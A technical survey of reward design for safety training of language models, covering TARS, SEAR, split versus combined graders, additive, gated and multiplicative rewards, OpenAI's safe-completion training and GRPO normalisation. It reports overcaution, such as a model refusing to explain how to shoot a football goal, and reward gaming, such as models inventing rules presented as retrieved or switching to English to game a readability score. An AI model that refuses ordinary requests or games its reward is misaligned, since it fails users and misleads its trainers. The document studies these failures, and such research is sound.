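A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the developer has to decide whether graders should score the reasoning too. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, scored the content of the answer only. Their recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), briefly trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then trains it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. Some of these prompts are harmful, and the rest are split evenly between ordinary instructions and OR-Bench prompts that only look harmful. The researchers trained five versions, with the harmful share ranging from 10% to 90%.

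The reward depends on the type of prompt:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{harmful prompt, } m \ge 0.1 \\ \sigma(g) & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the highest harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, that a moderation classifier gives the answer in any category. The score $g$ comes from a general preference grader, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reasoning is between the right markers and 0 otherwise. On a harmful prompt, a stock refusal or an irrelevant reply earns full marks, so refusing loses marks only on harmless prompts.

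When Kim and colleagues left harmless prompts out of training, the reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, the model reasoned about the risk of helping someone injure another player and declined to explain. A version trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts answered the question at length. Across the five versions, those trained on a larger share of harmful prompts were safer, refused more and had shorter reasoning.

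TARS gave a better trade-off than SFT, RL without reasoning, or DPO (Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model). In one test, another language model kept rewriting harmful prompts to get past each tested model's defences. Among responses with intact reasoning markers, TARS withstood 94.5% of these attacks, compared with 73.0% for the SFT version. TARS also reasoned longer when the right response was less obvious, averaging 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that a model may not be qualified to give.

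Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that such reasoning is often a rubber stamp for a decision the model has in effect already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that the reasoning rarely explored a harmful course of action. When it did, the answer tended to be harmful as well. Their method, SEAR, rewards harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer, on the theory that a model which has worked through the dangerous reading of a prompt can better tell whether it applies. On harmful prompts, the two scores are:

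$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(m(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - m(y)$$

In these formulas, $z$ is the reasoning, $y$ is the answer and $m$ is again the highest score from a moderation classifier. The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for making the reasoning still more harmful. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the model refused.

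Kim and Kumar's first two designs failed. The first added the two scores and applied the total to the whole rollout. Answer safety soon levelled off, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. The second skipped rollouts whose answers already had the top safety score. Training then focused mainly on answer safety, and the model did less of the harmful exploration they wanted. The final design computes separate advantages for the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens so that, unlike in basic GRPO, the score for one part doesn't reinforce the other.

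Kim and Kumar scored each model by the quadratic mean of how often it withstood attacks and how often it answered harmless prompts from XSTest, FORTRESS and a third benchmark. SEAR, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930. Training on answer safety alone gave 0.892, training on the summed reward gave 0.910, and a 7-billion-parameter TARS model scored 0.909. The quadratic mean is an odd choice, since a model that refuses everything would score 0.707, compared with an F1 of 0. The choice of mean makes little difference for high scores, because a score of 0.930 requires an ordinary average of at least 0.927. SEAR is most fairly compared with the models trained on answer safety alone and on the summed reward, because Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for all three, but not for the TARS model.

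Using separate advantages helped less when the researchers inserted harmful reasoning at the start of a response. In this test, SEAR's answers to one set of harmful prompts scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.894 for the model trained on the summed reward and 0.610 for an ordinary Qwen model of similar size.

SEAR is also poorly suited to products that display the model's reasoning. In one published example, the model reasons through a blackmail scheme in some detail before refusing to help. The Qwen team's reward suits such products better because it requires the reasoning to be safe too.

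### One grader or separate graders

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested whether one grader can learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small reward models on comparisons Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, using the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both. They then gave each model pairs of responses to XSTest prompts and counted how often it scored the right response higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

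| Grader's training data | Prompts to answer | Prompts to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The harmlessness grader scored the refusal higher almost regardless of the prompt. The mixed grader partly distinguished prompts that a model should answer from those it should refuse, but it still scored the refusal higher on 36% of the prompts that a model should answer. Training a policy against the mixed grader would therefore reward refusals on many of those prompts.

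Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% for a random selection. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed grader reduced its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to either goal reduced it by at most slightly more than a point. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal grader into the mixed one. On harmlessness tasks, activity from one grader tended to raise the mixed grader's accuracy and activity from the other tended to lower it, which suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the effect was close to zero.

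These graders were tiny by current standards, and the results suggest that the conflict between the two goals shrinks as graders get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed grader's accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 6 points below that of the single-goal graders at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The gap did not shrink steadily in the GPT-2 family, though results for its largest model varied a lot between training runs. Bai and colleagues found the same tendency in models of up to 52 billion parameters, so a large grader can probably learn both goals with little loss of accuracy.

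Separate graders still give the developer more control. Kim and colleagues tried replacing the moderation score with the general preference grader on harmful prompts. The resulting models had a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, but covered a narrower range of it. With separate graders, the developer could move the models further towards safety by changing the mix of prompts. Separate scores also make it easier to see which grader is causing a model to refuse too much.

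### When the grader is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that RL reinforces whatever scores well, including responses that the grader scores highly by mistake. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) gives an example from training a model to label requests as harmful or harmless and explain each label. An early reward counted overlapping keywords, so the model could score well even when its explanation contradicted its label. A stricter reward replaced it and gave credit only if a response passed all of a judge's checks. Preference graders make subtler mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured of two responses 89.5% of the time, and concluded that standard training can magnify small quirks in the preference data.

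A grader can also apply its maker's policy accurately but give labels that are wrong under the developer's policy. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for borderline content. When the Qwen team counted that label as unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter classifier's F1 was 90.8 on one public set of prompts and 69.5 on another with more permissive labels. Counting it as safe changed the scores to 76.3 and 82.8. A developer who uses a safety grader without checking such choices adopts its maker's boundary between over-refusal and harmful compliance.

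Mu and colleagues reply that human feedback has the same weakness, and their first run supports them, since the model that refused everything was trained on human ratings. They also argue that rules are easier to fix, because correcting the grader's instructions changes every score at once, whereas a mistake in the annotators' guidance may mean replacing the data. Developers can also check the combined reward on held-out responses before training starts. Mu and colleagues concede that replacing human raters with a model reduces human oversight and may magnify the grader's biases, and they suggest using both human raters and a model.

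Another safeguard is to test the finished model with graders that played no part in training, as the Qwen team did, but their results can differ widely. WildGuard rated the team's final model 98.1% safe, which implies a failure rate of 1.9%, while a large Qwen model used as a judge gave a failure rate of 13.5%, seven times as high. Human checks are needed to resolve a difference that large.

The argument that rules are easier to repair is convincing, but a low error rate before training is less reassuring. Mu and colleagues measured theirs on responses written to specification, and RL can produce responses that nobody thought to include. Accuracy also varied between propositions, even for their largest grader. It was right 98.3% of the time about whether a response stated that the model could not help, but only 82.9% of the time about whether the response fully answered the request. During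 training, the grader could therefore miss an incomplete answer more easily than an open refusal.

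## Adding, gating and multiplying the reward terms

Once separate graders have scored a response, the developer needs a rule for combining their scores into a single reward. The rule matters as much as the graders, because changing it can make a dangerous answer earn more reward than a careful one, even if the scores stay the same.

### Three rules on one request

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, and two graders give each response a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1. The scores in the table are invented. The last four columns show the reward under addition (with two different weights), a gate and multiplication, with the highest reward in bold.

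| Response | $h$ | $s$ | $h+s$ | $3h+s$ | $h$ if $s \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | $h \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, with quantities | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | **3.1** | 0 | 0.10 |
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer, naming the combinations | 0.6 | 1.0 | **1.6** | 2.8 | 0.6 | **0.60** |
| Borderline answer, hinting at proportions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | **0.8** | 0.48 |

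The shop's developer wants the safe partial answer, which scores highest under plain addition and under multiplication. Tripling the weight on helpfulness makes the full answer score highest, and the gate makes the borderline answer score highest.

GRPO makes every rollout that scores above the group mean more likely, not only the highest-scoring one. Under $h+s$, the gate and $h \times s$, the partial and borderline answers score above the mean, and the refusal and the full answer with quantities score below it, so the first update would be similar under all three rules. The updates differ later, when most rollouts are partial or borderline answers and GRPO compares them mainly with each other. Under $3h+s$, the full answer with quantities gets a positive advantage from the first update, and only the refusal gets a negative one.

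### What each rule assumes

A weighted sum trades helpfulness against safety at a constant rate. Under $h+s$, a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.2 in safety, whether the response was harmless or already dangerous. Changing the weight can also abruptly change which response is preferred. In the example, the partial answer wins when the weight on helpfulness is below 2, the borderline answer wins between 2 and 2.5, and the full answer wins above 2.5. Raising the weight from 1.9 to 2.6 would therefore change the preferred response from a completely safe one to a dangerous one.

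Developers usually choose such weights by trial and error. *SAVeR²* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, adds weighted scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a base score. Of the several weightings tested, equal weights gave the highest safety compliance on two sets of adversarial prompts. Neither set measures over-refusal, so the result doesn't show which weighting would have caused the least of it.

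A gate depends on a well-placed threshold and a grader that is accurate near it. If the safety score of the borderline answer slipped from 0.6 to 0.49, its reward would drop from 0.8 to 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the partial answer would get the highest reward. The policy also gains nothing by making a response safer once it passes the threshold, and a mild violation that fails the gate scores the same as a severe one. A hard gate can also leave too little training signal when nearly every rollout fails it.

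Gates suit faults that no amount of quality should offset. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, the model can look up safety rules with a tool before it answers. The reward is mostly a sum, and each malformed lookup subtracts 0.4 points. But some models invented rules and presented them as retrieved, so a response that does this gets a total reward of 0. The format score that Kim and colleagues multiply into their reward is also a gate, since it is either 0 or 1. Developers also use gates for length, for instance by rewarding brevity only in correct answers.

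Multiplying the scores makes the value of improving one depend on the other. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 to the reward of a fully safe response, but only 0.01 to that of the full answer with quantities, which has a safety score of 0.1. A given percentage change in either score always changes the reward by the same percentage, so halving either score halves the reward.

Tripling every helpfulness score changed the winner under addition, but it would leave the order under multiplication unchanged. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score can change the order under multiplication, though not under addition. For example, the refusal and the full answer tie at 0.10 under $h \times s$, but if the developer added 0.5 to every helpfulness score, the refusal would score 0.60 and the full answer 0.15. A developer who multiplies scores therefore has to check which responses the grader scores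 near zero, and especially how it scores refusals.

Multiplication also does not impose a strict safety limit. With a helpfulness of 0.8, the borderline answer would score higher than the partial answer if the borderline answer's safety score rose above 0.75. Multiplication rules out trade-offs only when the safety score is zero or close to it.

### Why a weighted sum misses parts of a frontier

Some points on a Pareto frontier never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The balanced model that refused 75% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones is an example. On a chart with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, all responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last available point. That point can be on a part of the frontier that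 bulges outwards, but not inside a dent. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) derives this limitation from the supporting hyperplane theorem, which extends the picture to any number of goals.

In the four-response example, a small change in safety score can determine whether any weight selects the borderline answer. At that answer's helpfulness of 0.8, a straight line from the partial answer to the full answer passes through a safety score of 0.55. The borderline answer has a safety score of 0.6, just above the line, so some weights select it. If its safety score were 0.5, it would still be on the frontier, since no other response would beat it on both goals, but it would be below the line and no weight would select it. It would come closest at a weight of 2.25 on helpfulness, where it would total 2.30 and the partial and full answers would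 each total 2.35.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that on a frontier that curves inwards all the way, only the two endpoints can maximize a weighted sum. The paper also objects that a weighted sum gives the same score to responses that balance the objectives very differently, so training on them can teach a model conflicting patterns. For example, the full answer and the hard refusal both score 1.1. They also tie under multiplication, so the problem applies to single-number rewards in general.

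Nonlinear rules can select some trade-offs that weighted sums miss. If the borderline answer has a safety score of 0.5, multiplying safety by the cube of helpfulness gives it 0.256, compared with 0.216 for the partial answer and 0.1 for the full answer. A plain product can still rank a balanced model below lopsided ones. The balanced model gets 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, while each lopsided rival gets 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

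The weighted Tchebycheff rule does not depend on the shape of the frontier. It compares each candidate with an ideal point, such as the best score available on every goal, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_{H}\; \max_{j}\; \lambda_j\,\big(z_j^{*} - f_j(H)\big)$$

Here $f_j(H)$ is the score of candidate $H$ on goal $j$, $z_j^{*}$ is the ideal score and $\lambda_j$ is the goal's weight. With an ideal of 95% on both goals and equal weights, the balanced model's largest shortfall is 20 points and each lopsided model's is 35, so the balanced model ranks higher.

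*Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this rule to improve harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and manages its tools and prompts. The paper notes that the advantage matters only when the goals trade off against each other. On one security benchmark, two harnesses shared the frontier in early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both goals. The rule still helped guide the search by rejecting a change that improved one goal by sacrificing the other.

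For language model rewards, choosing a bad weight seems a greater danger than missing a point where the frontier curves inward. In the original example, a weighted sum can select any response on the frontier, including the dangerous one, depending on the weights.

A related but more serious problem is that a sum does not penalise a policy for alternating between extremes. A policy that gave the full answer half the time and the hard refusal the other half would average 0.55 on both goals. Its average reward under $h+s$ would be 1.1, the same as for a policy that always scored 0.55 on each. Under $h \times s$, the alternating policy would average 0.10 and the consistent one about 0.30. Multiplication thus favours a response that is moderately good on both goals over a mixture of responses that each fail on one.

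### Early switches and caps

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat model, gives an early example of a rule that switches between two graders:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ carries a safety tag, or if } r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the response to prompt $x$, and $r_{\text{safety}}$ and $r_{\text{help}}$ are the two graders' scores. Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then spread the scores out with the logit function and whitened them (this normally means rescaling to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), partly to keep them in proportion to the KL penalty.

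For the cleaning-product question, the result depends on the tag. If Meta had tagged the prompt, the hard refusal and the partial answer would tie at 1.0, so the reward would not encourage the policy to be useful. Without the tag, the borderline answer would get the highest reward, 0.8. The full answer's safety score of 0.1 is below the threshold, so that score would be its reward, the same as the refusal's.

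The threshold also missed many unsafe responses. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. At that rate, nearly half of the unsafe responses to untagged prompts would have earned their full helpfulness score. Most of the protection therefore had to come from tagging the right prompts.

Safety and helpfulness both still improved over successive rounds of training. After the third round of RL, Meta's own reward models scored the model above the ChatGPT of the time on both. With GPT-4 as judge, the final model's lead was smaller, but it won more than 60% of comparisons. The design may be one reason Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, although its default instructions also encouraged caution. *DeepSeek-R1* later used a simpler switch, with one grader per prompt and no threshold.

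The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* applies a safety grader and a helpfulness grader to every response. The reward is the helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals.

An unsafe response cannot score above −10, so extra helpfulness never lifts it past an ordinary safe answer that scores above −10. The caps rank refusals between unsafe responses and ordinary safe answers. The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, so even a correct refusal scored −5 or less. The rule is based on the assumption that every harmful request has some safe and useful reply, such as a warning or a lawful alternative.

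The model kept its low refusal rate but got worse at science and mathematics. With reasoning on, its score fell from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 65.6 to 63.5 on the AIME mathematics exam. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, rose from 13.7 to 16.6. The Qwen team says that the model retains high general capability, but this somewhat overstates the result given the drop on GPQA.

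### Safe-completion training

OpenAI adopted multiplication for GPT-5 in August 2025, in a method Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. They argue that earlier training taught models when to refuse but not enough about what makes an output unsafe. o3's opposite responses to the two pyrotechnic prompts are an example.

The method builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as erotic content or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which outputs are safe. To make SFT examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt, the specification, and an instruction to consult it. A judge model discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the specification from the remaining prompts, so the trained model has to recall the specification and apply it.

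Under deliberative alignment, the model chose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training gives it three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers in full when the request carries no material risk.
- **Safe-completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives when it cannot safely meet even part of the request.

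In one SFT example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out of a shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

RL then refines these behaviours with two graders, which score the final response and ignore the reasoning. The safety grader gives 1 to a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 to a severe or definite violation, and something in between to a borderline, low-severity one. The helpfulness grader also gives a single score from 0 to 1, and there are two ways to earn a high one. A response is directly helpful if it does the task the user set. It is indirectly helpful if it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example with a well-reasoned refusal and relevant alternatives. The reward for response $i$ is the product:

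$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Indirect helpfulness is as important to this design as the multiplication. If the grader scored only direct helpfulness, every refusal would score near zero, so the policy would have almost nothing to gain from any response to a request with no safe direct answer. With indirect helpfulness, a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative can earn a high reward, while a bare refusal still earns little. The Qwen team, by contrast, caps the reward at −5 for every response the grader labels a refusal, even a considerate one.

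On the pyrotechnic prompt that o3 answered in full, GPT-5 declined to give currents, battery types or misfire probabilities. It pointed the user to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. The prompt also said "Be concise", and GPT-5's reply included five bullet points of suggestions. The product has no separate length term, so the response could lose reward for wordiness only if one of the two graders marked it down.

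The user's intent still matters in this scheme, because OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. For example, if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse a question that it could answer for a student.

### Results of the matched experiment

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. The researchers also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

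A grader model judged the safety of each response and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The roughly 9,000 prompts came from ChatGPT, and two-thirds of them were about illicit behaviour. In the matched pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. It raised helpfulness slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds.

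Human reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit topics. Three to five people judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which response. They did not have OpenAI's policy, so their safety ratings reflect their own views of what could enable harm.

| | Matched pair: refusal training | Matched pair: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
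| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models on the balance of safety and helpfulness. The share of responses that they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower for the safe-completion model in the matched pair, and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

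Yuan and colleagues also graded how harmful the unsafe responses were, on a four-level scale that combines severity with the likelihood of real harm. In both comparisons, safe-completion training was associated with milder failures. The largest reported difference was on 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were rated as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts, so its lower percentage was not simply the result of adding many mild failures.

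On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the matched safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. A reply that offers context and alternatives can include harmful details, which a bare refusal cannot. OpenAI suggests that the additional failures are probably low in severity. The human ratings are consistent with this, because the same model produced fewer clearly unsafe responses on illicit topics, but those ratings cover benign and dual-use prompts as well as malicious ones.

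### How well the evidence supports the method

The automatic helpfulness scores need careful interpretation because they average only over responses that the grader marked safe. Suppose ten dual-use prompts include four easy ones and six hard ones. Both models answer the easy ones safely and in full, scoring 4 points per answer. On the hard ones, the refusal-trained model refuses three, scoring 1 point each, and answers three in full but unsafely. The safe-completion model gives six safe partial answers, scoring 3 points each. Over safe responses only, the refusal-trained model averages 2.7 and the safe-completion model averages 3.4. If the three unsafe answers also counted, at 4 points each, the refusal-trained model would average 3.1. More than half of the gap would come from excluding its three full but unsafe answers.

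A developer has good reason to give no credit for unsafe detail, but the average then leaves out the help that legitimate users got from answers containing it.

Human reviewers rated 13% of the refusal-trained model's responses and 10% of the safe-completion model's as unsafe. At those rates, leaving out the unsafe responses could shift the comparison by at most about 0.7 points on the four-point scale. That is too little to erase a gain of more than a full point on malicious prompts, but it might erase the small gains on benign and dual-use prompts. The human comparisons are better evidence of helpfulness because reviewers judged both responses to a prompt even when one was unsafe.

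The model clearly scores higher on malicious prompts, but the value of that gain is uncertain. A bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition, so a model trained to add safety information or alternatives to its refusals will score higher almost automatically. Someone who really wants to steal earbuds may get little from advice to save up for them. People whose legitimate requests look malicious are the most likely to benefit, and OpenAI's classifier is known to classify some of those requests as malicious.

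The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is much weaker evidence about the training method. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, and any of these could have made GPT-5 safer. On the biological prompts, the two models in the matched pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking's overall safety advantage on those prompts is therefore hard to attribute to safe-completion training alone. The claim about milder failures is better supported, because the matched pair showed the same shift.

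Even in the matched experiment, the safe-completion model differed in several ways. It had different SFT examples, a third response mode, a helpfulness grader that credits good refusals, and a multiplied reward. Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that kept everything else and replaced $h \times s$ with a sum or a gate. Their results are good evidence that the whole package beats refusal training, but not that multiplication is responsible. In the invented example, plain addition gave the same response the highest reward. Much of the improvement could come simply from rewarding partial answers and constructive refusals.

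### Safe-completions in later OpenAI models

Yuan and colleagues present safe-completions as the next step after rule-based rewards, the method OpenAI developed for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), every GPT-5 model uses safe-completions. The card compares gpt-5-main, the faster model without extended reasoning, with its predecessor GPT-4o, and the results are less favorable than those in the paper. The new model was significantly safer on violent and non-violent illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions. Most dual-use requests fall in these areas, so the improvement fits the theory behind the method. The new model was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, though OpenAI's reviewers found the sexual content failures to be of low severity.

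The approach then became part of OpenAI's general rules for model behavior. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says that some categories of instruction "require refusal or safe completion", so outright refusal remains an option. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

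By September 2026, "safe completion rate" was the main safety metric for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI defines it as the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break policy. A flat refusal meets this definition, so the metric does not measure what distinguished safe-completion training. OpenAI reports over-refusal separately. The metric's name is also not evidence that OpenAI still multiplies two scores to produce the reward.

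OpenAI trained stricter limits for users under 18 into Astra itself. Astra can also refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk. The same question about a firing circuit could therefore get general guidance in one account and a refusal in another, so a single over-refusal rate no longer describes how the model treats everyone.

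## How normalisation changes the weights developers set

A developer who adds several reward terms together gives each one a weight, but the weight only partly determines how strongly a term affects training. GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt, so a term has an effect only if its scores differ between them. If all 16 responses have a safety score of 1, the safety term raises every total by the same amount and leaves the update unchanged, even with a weight of 100.

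### Stated and effective weights

GRPO normally adds up the weighted terms first, then normalises the total with the group's mean and standard deviation. Some algebra turns the resulting advantage into a sum over the terms:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\; z_{k,j}, \qquad z_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the score of rollout $j$ on term $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer set. Term $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group, and the totals have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{total}}$. The normalised score $z_{k,j}$ is on the same scale for every term, so a term's effective weight is $w_k\sigma_k$. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3 and safety has one of 0.05, equal stated weights give helpfulness six times the effective weight of safety.

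In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more between rollouts. Under GRPO, a Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by answering in English, because the readability measure gave high marks to text without difficult Japanese words. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports a milder version of the same effect in speech generation. Without separate normalisation, the sound-quality reward, which varied more, improved faster, and the other reward improved more slowly.

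### Normalising each term separately

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy was to normalise every term within the group before adding them. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which does the same but adds weights and a final step. The two procedures differ in their order:

- **GRPO:** add the weighted scores, then normalise the total within the group.
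- **GDPO:** normalise each term within the group to get $z_{k,j}$, add the weighted results, then normalise the sums across the whole training batch.

For rollout $j$ of prompt $i$, GDPO computes:

$$S_{i,j} = \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i,j}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,j} = \frac{S_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The batch-wise step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds terms. It divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it does not change the balance between terms. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

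NVIDIA's main example has two yes-or-no rewards and two rollouts. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages stay the same. GDPO normalises each reward separately, to −0.71 and 0.71 in this second case, and adds the results. This gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch-wise step, so the rollout that earns both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward.

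GDPO does not preserve every distinction. If three rollouts each total 1, two by earning one reward and the third by earning the other, GDPO with equal weights still gives all three an advantage of zero, because each rollout's normalised score on one reward is the negative of its score on the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would separate these rollouts. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, make a more careful claim about rewards that can take any value. They prove that GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with the same total, given the same competing rollouts, whereas GDPO can give them different advantages.

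Normalising each score separately also makes the relative weights of the goals vary from one prompt to the next. A weighted sum of raw scores keeps them constant, but under GDPO a one-point difference in score $k$ counts for $w_k/\sigma_k$, and $\sigma_k$ depends on the prompt. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026), which applies GRPO to control problems, proves that summing first preserves the stated weights on the raw scores, while normalising first changes them. A developer whose scores are already on a meaningful common scale therefore has a reason to sum first. GDPO suits scores from unrelated graders, because a difference of 0.1 may mean something very different for each grader.

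A third option is fixed scaling. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation from older data and used those numbers throughout training. This also prevented the readability problem, and did only slightly worse than normalising rewards separately within each group. They concluded that what matters is a reasonable scale for each reward. But the right numbers differ between datasets, and the wrong ones made training unstable.

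Fixing the reward itself helped about as much as changing the normalisation. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. After the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, these rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and both models beat the untrained one in over 70% of comparisons.

### The tool-calling experiment

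Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes structured requests to outside software. The format reward was 1 if all required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched the reference. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt, and averaged the results of five runs.

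| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows the results of a simpler fix, in which GRPO only subtracts the mean. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1, so the two cases in NVIDIA's example get different advantages again. The model trained this way had about as high a correctness reward during training as the GDPO model, but it never produced the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability.

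The scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific reason, which they did not test. Suppose two of the four rollouts in a group have the right format and all four are equally correct. GRPO divides by the small standard deviation of the group's total rewards, so its advantages are as large as those of a group whose correctness scores are split between −3 and 3. Without the division, the first group's advantages would be one-sixth as large as the second's, and correctness could easily outweigh format across the batch.

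GDPO's own lead over GRPO is modest. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

### Easy rewards are learned first

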